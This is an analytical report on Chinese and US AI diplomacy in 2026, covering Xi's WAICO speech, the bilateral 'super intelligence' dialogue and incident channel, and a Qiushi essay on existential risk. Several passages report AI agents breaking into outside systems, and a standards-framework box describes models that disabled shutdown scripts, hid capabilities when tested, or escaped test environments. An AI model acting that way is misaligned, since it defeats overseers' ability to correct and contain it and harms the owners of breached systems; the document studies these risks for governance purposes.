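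Xi's offers to developing countries were more specific than anything he proposed on safety. China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will work with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI. It will also help 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-based system that warns of dangerous weather. The training is modest in scale. If spread evenly, it would come to seven or eight places a year for each of the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, a UN negotiating bloc.

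The slogan 人类命运共同体 does not appear in the bilingual text of Xi's speech, although he was launching the main institution of his AI diplomacy before representatives of more than 100 countries and organisations. He may have seen no need for it, or he may have left it out for the sake of guests who disliked it. He still drew on the doctrine's vocabulary of common security, common prosperity and respect among civilisations.

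### How specialists read the speech

DigiChina's *Forum* collected reactions from five specialists. They disagreed about how much Xi's words on control meant.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. At a closed Politburo study session in January 2026, he had spoken of loss of control over future technologies in general. Arcesati thought the mention of inherent risks might show concern about flaws in model design. She was not convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used a broad definition that included preserving human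 judgement and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave more weight to the warning's place in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or include it in a list, but Xi made it a separate proposal. Lu thinks Beijing saw the dangers of advanced models as remote while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to address them as the gap closed. Lu allows that the motive may be to look like a credible leader to foreign audiences, which would make the speech weaker evidence that Beijing fears these dangers.

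The two readings imply different policies. If Xi is worried about systems that escape human direction, Chinese regulators should begin to restrict what developers may train or release, and pay for more research into controlling models. If he mostly means political control, they will tighten supervision of what chatbots say and who may use them. Arcesati was watching for this difference. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, measures that would fit either reading.

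Schaefer also noted that Xi had reaffirmed open source, despite speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to abandon it because of its cost and the growing danger of releasing powerful models. She sees a commercial and strategic motive, since developing countries that adopt cheap Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese technology. Samm Sacks, who attended the conference, said officials on stage used careful language for companies to interpret, while smaller sessions worked on questions such as whether AI agents should be legally liable for what they do.

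Johanna Costigan of DigiChina wrote that officials in Washington tend to dismiss lines about the diversity of civilisations, but that Xi was not speaking to them. Leaders of countries with no advanced AI laboratories have more reason to listen to an offer of protection against exclusion. Costigan doubted that Beijing would honour its own principle in every case, and gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data and languages to avoid relying on Chinese models.

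### From a common danger to a common asset

Xi used 共同, the Chinese word for "common" or "jointly", eight times in the speech. He spoke of common prosperity, common security and the common values of all humanity. He called AI a precious asset and the product of humanity's common wisdom. He did not apply the word to any risk, and the only thing he asked countries to jointly oppose was the stretching of the concept of national security.

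The argument that a shared catastrophe calls for cooperation rests on a common fate, because everyone would suffer if AI went badly wrong, whether or not they owned any of it. In Shanghai, AI was treated as a technology held in common, and the wrong to prevent was that a few countries might keep it for themselves. In August 2025, in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景*, Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University had already described China's approach as common security in place of unilateral monopoly. They contrast common security with one country's dominance, not with an accident that harms everyone.

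The change matters for relations with Washington. If what countries have in common is a danger, the United States is a fellow victim and a necessary partner, but if it is an asset, the United States is the country that holds most of it and will not share. A Chinese research institute took the second view to its conclusion when it described the world as choosing between an inclusive Chinese path built around WAICO and an American path of export controls and exclusive blocs, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

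There is still a serious argument for including access and representation. The governments that would suffer from a catastrophe have almost no influence over whether one happens. According to Tanner and colleagues, a UN scientific panel estimated in July 2026 that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A system that escaped control in either country could harm Lesotho or Dominica, whose governments had no say in building it. If people who bear a risk should have a voice in decisions about it, a rule that Beijing and Washington settled by themselves would be unfair even if it worked.

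Worldwide rules may also need to offer countries something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the right to build bombs and accepting inspections. A poor country that has nothing to gain from AI has little reason to police dangerous models on its own servers. Depending on one supplier is also risky. Shortly before the Shanghai conference, Washington briefly restricted foreign access to the American company Anthropic's models. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that such policy changes can make China look like the more predictable partner.

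Beijing did not create the demand for capacity building. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days before the WAICO signing, after receiving more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Chinese diplomats who put capacity building ahead of safety therefore share the priority of most of the governments they deal with, though the ranking doesn't show which order would better protect those governments' citizens.

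Unlike the nuclear treaty, WAICO gives its members access to technology without requiring restraint in return. None of the functions Magliveras lists would oblige members to restrict their own activities, and no inspectors check what they do. Blablová concludes that WAICO treats safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than their Western counterparts. Distributing these models could spread the danger unless WAICO also promotes stricter testing, which she thinks would be a real gain.

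WAICO also gives its members no say in the decisions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. They can vote on standards, training and cooperation, but not on what leading Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot may build, even though China hosts the organisation. They have no influence over American laboratories either. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects China to influence the members instead. He argues that an institution that trains officials and sets standards gradually makes its sponsor's approach normal, and that China's approach gives governments control over information.

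The charge that Chinese diplomacy has neglected safety in favor of development is only partly true. Attention to safety grew in its declarations between 2025 and 2026, but hardly at all in WAICO. The 2025 Action Plan had one point on safety out of 13, while four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) dealt with it, covering human control, the most advanced models, AI agents, and misuse by terrorists or criminals. The hosts asked leading AI companies to equip their models with guardrails, and proposed crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" against terrorist and criminal misuse. But the statement's last paragraph described WAICO's task as helping the Global South to develop AI, and did not mention safety.

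Lu thinks Xi's new emphasis could be a "meaningful opening" to raise safety in other forums, including the AI dialogue that China and the United States were then arranging. There, a Chinese official could repeat Xi's sentence on loss of control without the complaint about national security that accompanied it in Shanghai, and an American official could agree to it without accepting WAICO.

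## Three leaders' meetings and the bilateral AI dialogue, May to December 2026

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, the most concrete step the two governments had taken on AI risk since the Lima understanding of 2024. China's published accounts of the three meetings do not contain the slogan "community with a shared future for mankind", and they differ from the American accounts on several points.

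### Beijing: a new formula and nothing on AI

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the 14 May talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has no passage on AI. Xi asked whether the two countries could "meet global challenges together" and mentioned "the future of humanity", but did not name any of the challenges. He spent longer on a new formula for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability", and said that building such a relationship "is not a slogan". He defined the formula as cooperation first, competition within limits, differences that both sides can manage, and a peace they can expect to last.

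Chinese officials have since repeated the formula much as they repeat the slogan, but Washington helped to word it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 17 May, describes strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", words missing from the Chinese readout. Chinese officials later adopted "fairness" and "reciprocity" and put "respect" in front of them. In Shenzhen, Xi called the three together the formula's new content. No American official had a similar part in writing the shared-future doctrine, which helps to explain why both governments can use the formula but only China uses the slogan.

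In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the May summit "almost unfruitful" in science and technology. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai was more hopeful, saying the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Xi spoke in September of *continuing* a dialogue, so the presidents may well have discussed AI in May even though the Chinese readout did not mention it. The first public details came from trade negotiators in September.

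### Washington: two records of one agreement

On Sunday 20 September, four days before the presidents met, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent held talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He said he hoped the two sides would work out protocols and reach a common view of the main risks, which he listed as runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace.

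Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Officials had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. The new talks started among economic officials, on an agenda that also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and a trade truce due to expire on 10 November.

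Xi raised AI with Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the readout that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next day, he told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". He also said that AI "must be kept under human control".

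In the same readout, Chinese officials also recorded Trump's reply that "AI concerns the future of humanity", as quoted in *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026). The reply resembles a line in the preamble of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and nothing in the three readouts comes closer to the "shared future" frame. But it is a Chinese summary of what Trump said, and the White House had not published its own readout by the following morning. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that this was also China's position, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice).

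The White House published the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes its main sentence, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" where the two governments will discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. The next exchange was to take place by November, and the two countries would set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American account on the dialogue's subject, the November round and the channel.

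The two records use different names for the dialogue. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials kept writing "artificial intelligence", and their Shenzhen readout used "super intelligence" only when summarising Trump. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not show that the two governments plan to discuss the kind of system Zeng Yi warned about.

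Neither Xinhua nor the American reporters listed human control of AI among the agreed results. Xi raised the issue with Trump, and Bessent later said something similar, but the only joint commitment on it is still the one Xi made with Biden in Lima, which covers only nuclear launch decisions. The shared wording of September 2026 is also weaker than the climate precedent of 2014, when Obama and Xi jointly called climate change one of the greatest threats facing humanity. Trump and Xi agreed only to discuss AI's "risks and benefits".

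### An alert channel without a threshold

The incident channel is the part of the agreement most directly concerned with accidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could still misread a technical failure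 as an attack.

Suppose an American company loses track of an AI agent during a test, and the agent starts probing the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese defenders see an intrusion from American servers. Washington uses the channel to report an accident, but Beijing has to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The warning is useful only if the Americans can back it with evidence that Chinese engineers know how to check, such as the agent's logs, and if both sides agreed beforehand on what that evidence should look like. A telephone line can be ready in weeks, but engineers from both countries would need much longer to agree on the evidence.

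The two governments treated the related danger of military misreading separately. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI error in a weapon or an early-warning system might fall under either arrangement or neither.

The channel also connects only Washington and Beijing. Australia, the only government whose computers an AI agent has so far broken into by itself, is not part of it. Bessent has described the channel as a way for the two governments to notify each other of serious incidents involving their models, and neither has mentioned a duty to warn anyone else. If AI accidents threaten all humanity, as Chinese advocates of the talks argue, the channel covers only a small part of the problem, though probably the part most likely to start a war.

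### Shenzhen and the round due in November

The leaders met again on 19 November, on the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said at a dinner in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted to build the alert channel and to compare methods for testing large models.

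The Chinese readout, which the financial news outlet Yicai carried from state television, contains one sentence from Xi on AI. He said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI's 安全风险 (*anquan fengxian*, "safety risks" or "security risks"), and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese term can refer to a laboratory accident or to hacking. According to the same readout, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", and the two agreed to write an action plan for constructive strategic stability. The readout does not mention the AI dialogue, the channel or any joint safeguard.

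It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for it. On 24 November, the photo caption on Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as planned for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or what it had produced. Officials may have met around the summit without publicising it, since Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen. But the Commerce Ministry had disclosed the September session within four days, so a delay, or a meeting without results, seems a more likely explanation for the later silence than discretion.

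In his commentary, Abiri called the September agreement a good first step, but pointed out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He therefore wanted the two governments to discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models before release is similar, but exchanging methods does not require any company to use them.

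### Six Chinese texts compared

The table sets the three readouts beside Beijing's main AI texts for a worldwide audience.

| Text | Forum | Slogan used? | Catastrophe or loss of control named? | Action proposed on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Belt and Road forum, Beijing | Yes, once | Neither, but it asks for human control | Equal access, testing by level of risk, UN discussion of an institution |
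| Action Plan, July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | No | Neither | Capacity building, risk testing, sharing information on threats |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | No | Loss of control | Laws, monitoring, emergency response, help for the Global South |
| Readout, 14 May 2026 | Bilateral, Beijing | No | Neither, and no passage on AI | None |
| Readout, 24 September 2026 | Bilateral, Washington | No | Neither, but Xi asks for human control | Continue the dialogue, jointly prevent misuse |
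| Readout, 19 November 2026 | Bilateral, Shenzhen | No | Neither, but Xi asks for human control | Closer communication and coordination |

The entries for the Action Plan and the May and September readouts are based on official English versions, and translators have omitted the phrase before. However, Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), a separate English account of the September talks, does not contain it either.

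By 2026 Beijing's leading texts on AI omitted the slogan for both American and worldwide audiences. It is missing from the readouts, and also from the Action Plan and Xi's Shanghai speech, neither of which was written for Washington. The table therefore gives only weak support to the idea that Chinese officials keep the slogan for worldwide audiences and remove it when they talk to Americans.

The texts differ more clearly in the topics they raise alongside the danger. Those addressed to the whole world discuss access, capacity building and the Global South at length, and the readouts mention none of these. Beijing's complaint about American restrictions is also weaker in the readouts. In Shanghai Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", while in Washington he asked only that the two countries not guard against each other, and his sentence on AI in Shenzhen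 contains no complaint. The complaint appeared in the press instead. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, China Daily accused Washington in an editorial of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

One phrase, human control, does appear in both kinds of text. Xi or his officials asked for it in the 2023 Initiative, in the Shanghai speech and in the last two readouts. Bessent's version is "keeping human judgment firmly in command", so the idea, unlike the doctrine, has an American equivalent. But the phrase is vague. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a weapon has it under human control, and so does a government that uses one to watch its citizens. The readouts do not show Xi repeating to Trump the stronger phrase from his Shanghai speech, "loss of control", which names the event to be prevented. Officials may have cut it,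 though, because a readout compresses an hour or more of talk into a few paragraphs.

### Washington's reasons

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the talks on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China and described the task as reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

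In this speech Bessent used shared-risk language, but he did not appeal to a common fate or suggest that the danger made rivalry less important. In April, when he criticised Senator Sanders's panel with two Chinese researchers, he had said that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. The two statements are compatible, because Washington can warn Beijing about a runaway agent and compare testing methods with it while still trying to set the global standard itself.

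China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to Phoenix TV, he appealed to the "historical logic" of peaceful coexistence and to strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He did not appeal to the doctrine, although a dinner for Americans who favour good relations with China would have been an easy place to do so.

Trump was much less interested in AI's dangers. According to Stan, he called fears about AI a hoax in early September, and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology instead of reining it in and would reject any global mechanism to control it. He repeated that rejection at the APEC summit, on the day he met Xi. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI,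 but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to the Chinese readout, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" that day, without naming any joint guardrails. He may support some, but the public record does not show it.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to dialogue with China, but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said Washington rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

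Together, these statements form a fairly coherent position: companies answer under their own country's law for the harm their systems do, governments warn each other when something goes badly wrong, and no international body tells anyone what to build. Trump was presumably referring to company liability when he called the Justice Department a guardrail. Bessent likewise told CNBC that OpenAI's management was to blame for the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and that the laboratories were free to slow down at any time. This position has a gap for the most dangerous cases, because courts can make a company pay for a data breach but not for a catastrophe that leaves no one able to sue.

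### Did the doctrine prepare the ground?

A supporter of the frame could argue that it influenced policy inside China, where Americans would not see it. On this view, years of official talk about a common future made it respectable for Chinese scholars to recommend talks with a rival. The 2023 Initiative gave officials an approved phrase about human control, and in July 2026 Xi spoke of loss of control. Two months later, his officials agreed to a dialogue and a channel. Xiao Qian at Tsinghua has proposed something close to the channel, which suggests that scholars' ideas were at least available to officials.

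The timing counts against this account. Chinese diplomats had connected the doctrine to disasters from military AI by 2021, and to loss of control of AI in general by 2023. But the two governments' talks stopped after one session in Geneva in 2024 and did not visibly resume for more than two years. China held the doctrine throughout, so it cannot explain why the talks stopped or why they started again. The resemblance to Xiao's proposal also proves little, because the Americans themselves proposed an alert system in September.

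Chinese officials also had a chance to cite the doctrine as their reason. On 28 September a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should be the main channel. He called the AI dialogue an "important pathway towards AI for good and for all" and "integral" to constructive strategic stability. He could easily have used the shared-future slogan to answer a question about the whole world, but in Xinhua's account he used the bilateral formula. The doctrine may still have helped in internal arguments that outsiders cannot see, but in public, at most, the words about human control came from it.

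Each government's own interests explain more. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so accidents that cross borders were now in the news and no longer just a prediction. Both governments wanted to keep a trade truce alive, and AI was easy to add to that agenda. Neither wanted to mistake the other's accident for an attack. These interests also explain why the agreement is so limited. An alert channel is useful even to governments that expect to keep racing each other, and it fits Trump's wish to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

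Interests and shared danger are compatible explanations, though, because avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin the United States is already in the American interest. Bessent talked about "shared risks" and "common purpose" without any prompting from Chinese doctrine. The September agreement therefore supports the claim that both countries are in danger, but not the further claim that they agreed because they belong to one community.

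### Wang Yi and the step to worldwide rules

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the talks to address more than AI's risks. On 23 October, during a forum on global governance in Xiongan, near Beijing, he met two Americans (John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and the columnist Thomas Friedman). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that China and the United States have "the capability and the responsibility" to govern AI well. He said they should guard against risks and also "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", so that AI would promote common prosperity and safeguard common security.

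Wang did not use the slogan in Xinhua's account, but he drew on the doctrine. Common security and common prosperity are two of the five goals Xi set out in Geneva in 2017. Wang's remark is the best official example of the doctrine's vocabulary applied to work with Washington on AI. However, his reason for writing rules together was that AI should benefit everyone, rather than that it could cause a catastrophe.

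Wang was also stretching Beijing's position. Less than a month earlier, his ministry's spokesman had called the UN the main channel for governing AI, and now Wang was asking China and the United States to discuss rules for every country. The two statements are consistent only if China and the United States draft proposals and the UN decides on them. Wang did not spell out that order. Chinese diplomats have good reason to leave it vague, because many of the developing countries they court would dislike rules that Beijing and Washington had already settled.

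The sequence Wang wants, a US–China agreement followed by a worldwide one, has a precedent in climate policy. The joint announcement by the United States and China, the two largest emitters, in November 2014 came 13 months before the Paris agreement and made it easier for other countries to sign. But Obama wanted a worldwide agreement and saw the announcement as a way to get one, whereas Trump and Kratsios have already ruled one out for AI. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. It hosts the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Wang's account therefore fairly describes what Beijing hopes for, but Washington entered the talks on the condition that they not lead to a worldwide agreement.

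The talks could still produce something like worldwide rules without anyone negotiating them. If American and Chinese officials agreed on common pre-release tests for dangerous behaviour, and their companies adopted them, nearly every powerful model in the world would go through the same tests. Washington could deny that this was global governance, and Beijing could present it as a public good. People in other countries would be safer, but their governments would have had no say in choosing the tests.

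## The Qiushi essay of November 2026 and what the frame leaves out

On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), published an essay warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, discusses the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi* twice a month to explain the official line to members, and most issues open with a text by Xi.

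### The warning

Qing Yuan begins with familiar harms. Criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, and in 2026 they used AI to automate attacks on water and power systems in several cities. In war, AI command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming" that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. In an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan warns, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan concludes that these dangers cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

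These are the first two steps of the Chinese advocates' argument for talks with Washington. Qing Yuan leaves out the third, that humanity therefore shares one fate. The essay uses neither the slogan 人类命运共同体 nor the word for fate, *mingyun*. The nearest phrase is "the common well-being of all humanity", so the essay is another example of shared-risk language.

The essay is still a good test of the frame because Qing Yuan names the danger. A sceptic could blame the vagueness of earlier Chinese texts on Beijing's reluctance to do so, but that reluctance can't explain anything this essay leaves out.

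English-speaking commentators translate 智能爆发 in this passage as "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. On that reading, Qing Yuan may not mean an AI that rapidly improves itself. The statement about human survival means the same either way.

### How much weight the essay carries

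Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs, who reports Sheehan's assessment, adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that Qing Yuan does not call for slowing AI development.

Party convention supports the cautious reading, since a signed essay ranks far below a Congress report or a speech by Xi. Other senior officials have also ranked the dangers differently. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI that Thorbecke (2026) discusses in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, his second was cyber threats, and he did not mention human extinction. Rao (2026), in *Beijing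 issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six risks in Chen's essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. One would expect a security minister to put the regime first, but his essay shows that not every senior official had to repeat the survival warning yet.

There is also evidence that Qing Yuan was not speaking for the journal alone. Most of the essay's remedies repeat Xi's July speech in Shanghai, often word for word, including the image of AI as a fine horse. The essay's warning about survival goes beyond the speech, in which Xi spoke of preventing "loss of control". Nobody needed to add the warning to show loyalty, so it is better evidence of real concern than the borrowed passages. The editors also stood by the warning, rerunning it in full as a separate article on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting.

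TC260, the Chinese standards committee, had already used similar language in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026. The framework called for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" and for research into common norms on AI's "catastrophic risks". The essay therefore brought an idea from the technical bureaucracy to the Party's general readership. That makes the danger a safe subject for officials to raise, but it does not tell them what to do about it.

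### From human survival to weather warnings

The first of Qing Yuan's four remedies is for governments to speed up the development of tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and spot deepfakes, and to share them as open source. The second is flexible rules, with "red lines" that nobody may cross. The third is help for developing countries, including computing power and training.

To support the third, Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries account for 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of AI venture investment. Beijing counts China as a developing country, so this division puts China among the excluded. Yet Chinese companies made nine of the 27 most capable language models in the ranking that Chen Changhua cited in October.

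The fourth remedy deals with rivalry between blocs. Since broad agreement is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan wants governments to build trust through practical projects, starting in "low-sensitivity" areas: AI for climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. Qing Yuan also wants governments to make full use of the UN, WAICO and other multilateral platforms.

The remedies do not match the warning, because a joint flood-warning system will not constrain models that are already showing signs of escaping constraint, if that is what is happening. The argument for starting there is that officials who work together on floods may later trust each other on AI laboratories. But starting with easy subjects takes time, and by Qing Yuan's own account there may not be much. Qing Yuan writes that governance already lags far behind the technology and that talks on a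 single global standard often take years.

Some of these areas are also sensitive for China and the United States. The two governments fell out over COVID-19, and their joint climate diplomacy has stopped before. The list suits a Chinese ministry working with Laos or Kenya much better. It also resembles the offer Xi made in Shanghai to developing countries, which included an AI system for warning of dangerous weather.

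The choice of forum has a similar problem. Qing Yuan concedes that the UN, the most authoritative and representative framework, struggles to coordinate the work because of "multiple complex factors". The essay still assigns the problem to the UN, and also to WAICO, whose members have not given it the job of testing dangerous models.

Qing Yuan does not propose talks with Washington. The essay names the United States only once, alongside Europe, as a place where ethics starts from individual rights. Qing Yuan comes closest in calling for more "strategic communication" and remarking that falling trust between major powers has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay does not mention the AI dialogue that Xi and Trump had agreed to in September, or that China had already begun work on an incident channel with the United States. These omissions may only reflect the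 subject, since Qing Yuan was expanding on a speech about global governance.

Another proposal in the Chinese press that autumn also started small, but dealt more directly with the dangers of AI. Nicolas Miailhe, a French co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, spoke at the October forum in Xiongan where Wang Yi called for worldwide rules. He told the Shanghai news site The Paper, in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), that China and the United States should first agree on common limits for loss of control and malicious misuse. He said they should begin by monitoring and responding to AI incidents, and then bring in other countries. Miailhe and Qing Yuan both think trust grows from narrow projects, but Miailhe's project would teach officials something about dangerous AI even if it didn't build trust.

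### Who slows down

The frame does not settle who should slow down or by how much, and parts of the doctrine work against an agreement. It is hard to define a fair limit. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about five times China's computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If both countries halved their use of that computing power, the United States would keep its lead. If both accepted a ceiling at China's present level, the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its capacity and China would give up none. Each rule treats the two countries equally in some sense, but an American would reject the second, and a Chinese official could reject the first by citing the equal right to develop AI that Beijing wrote into the Global AI Governance Initiative.

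Chinese officials have so far refused to slow down. In September, American AI executives led by Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development at the frontier. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is understandable, since a pause called by the leading country would preserve its lead. Qing Yuan asks for innovation and risk control to advance together, without calling for slower innovation.

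Miailhe argued openly for slowing AI development without stopping it. He said the United States and China would have to agree on what not to do, because if either refused to be bound, others would have little reason to hold back. A Chinese site published his argument, and the website of a state youth newspaper reprinted it. So Chinese editors will print the case for a slowdown, at least when a foreigner makes it.

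### What sets off an alert

The frame does not specify which event should set off an alert, though Qing Yuan understands the problem. The essay describes flaws found in widely used open-source models in 2026, one of which hurt companies in dozens of countries. Governments differed in their criteria for reporting, thresholds for acting and rules on disclosure, and the resulting confusion delayed the response. The US–China incident channel has no public threshold either.

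TC260's drafters have come closer to supplying one. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, they describe models that refused an order to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that detected they were being tested and hid their capabilities, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The drafters took these cases from industry reports and list them as risks, but the cases could serve almost unchanged as a first list of events to report. Breakouts are the easiest to agree on, because they have a victim who will notice. Hidden capabilities are the hardest, because the developer may be the only one who knows and may prefer not to tell a rival government that its safety tests have failed.

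Safety information could also pass between people outside government, and Thorbecke wants direct channels for companies and researchers in the two countries to share it. Engineers could compare such cases faster than diplomats, though companies on both sides would worry about giving away commercial secrets or breaking their governments' rules on technology transfer.

### Who checks

The doctrine makes it harder to agree on verification. Xi put sovereign equality and non-interference at its centre. Qing Yuan applies these principles to AI, defending each country's right to choose how it governs the technology and rejecting a single regulatory template. They are hard to reconcile with an inspector who can enter a data centre and demand a training log. Qing Yuan sets out red lines but names no one to monitor them. Miailhe told The Paper that drawing red lines was not enough, and that governments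 also needed ways to check and enforce them before anyone came close to crossing them.

As a precedent, he cited France and Germany, which he said started with coal and steel after the Second World War. The members of the European Coal and Steel Community gave a joint authority real power over those industries, whereas the states in Xi's community keep all such powers.

The doctrine makes inspections harder for China to accept but does not rule them out. A government can invite inspectors without giving up its sovereignty, as China did in 1997 when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. A Chinese negotiator could cite that precedent, but the doctrine would mostly give arguments to colleagues who wanted to refuse.

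### What Chinese developers must do

The frame offers Chinese companies only the principle that AI must always remain under human control. Defenders of Beijing's approach can fairly answer that the details belong in domestic rules rather than in a foreign policy slogan.

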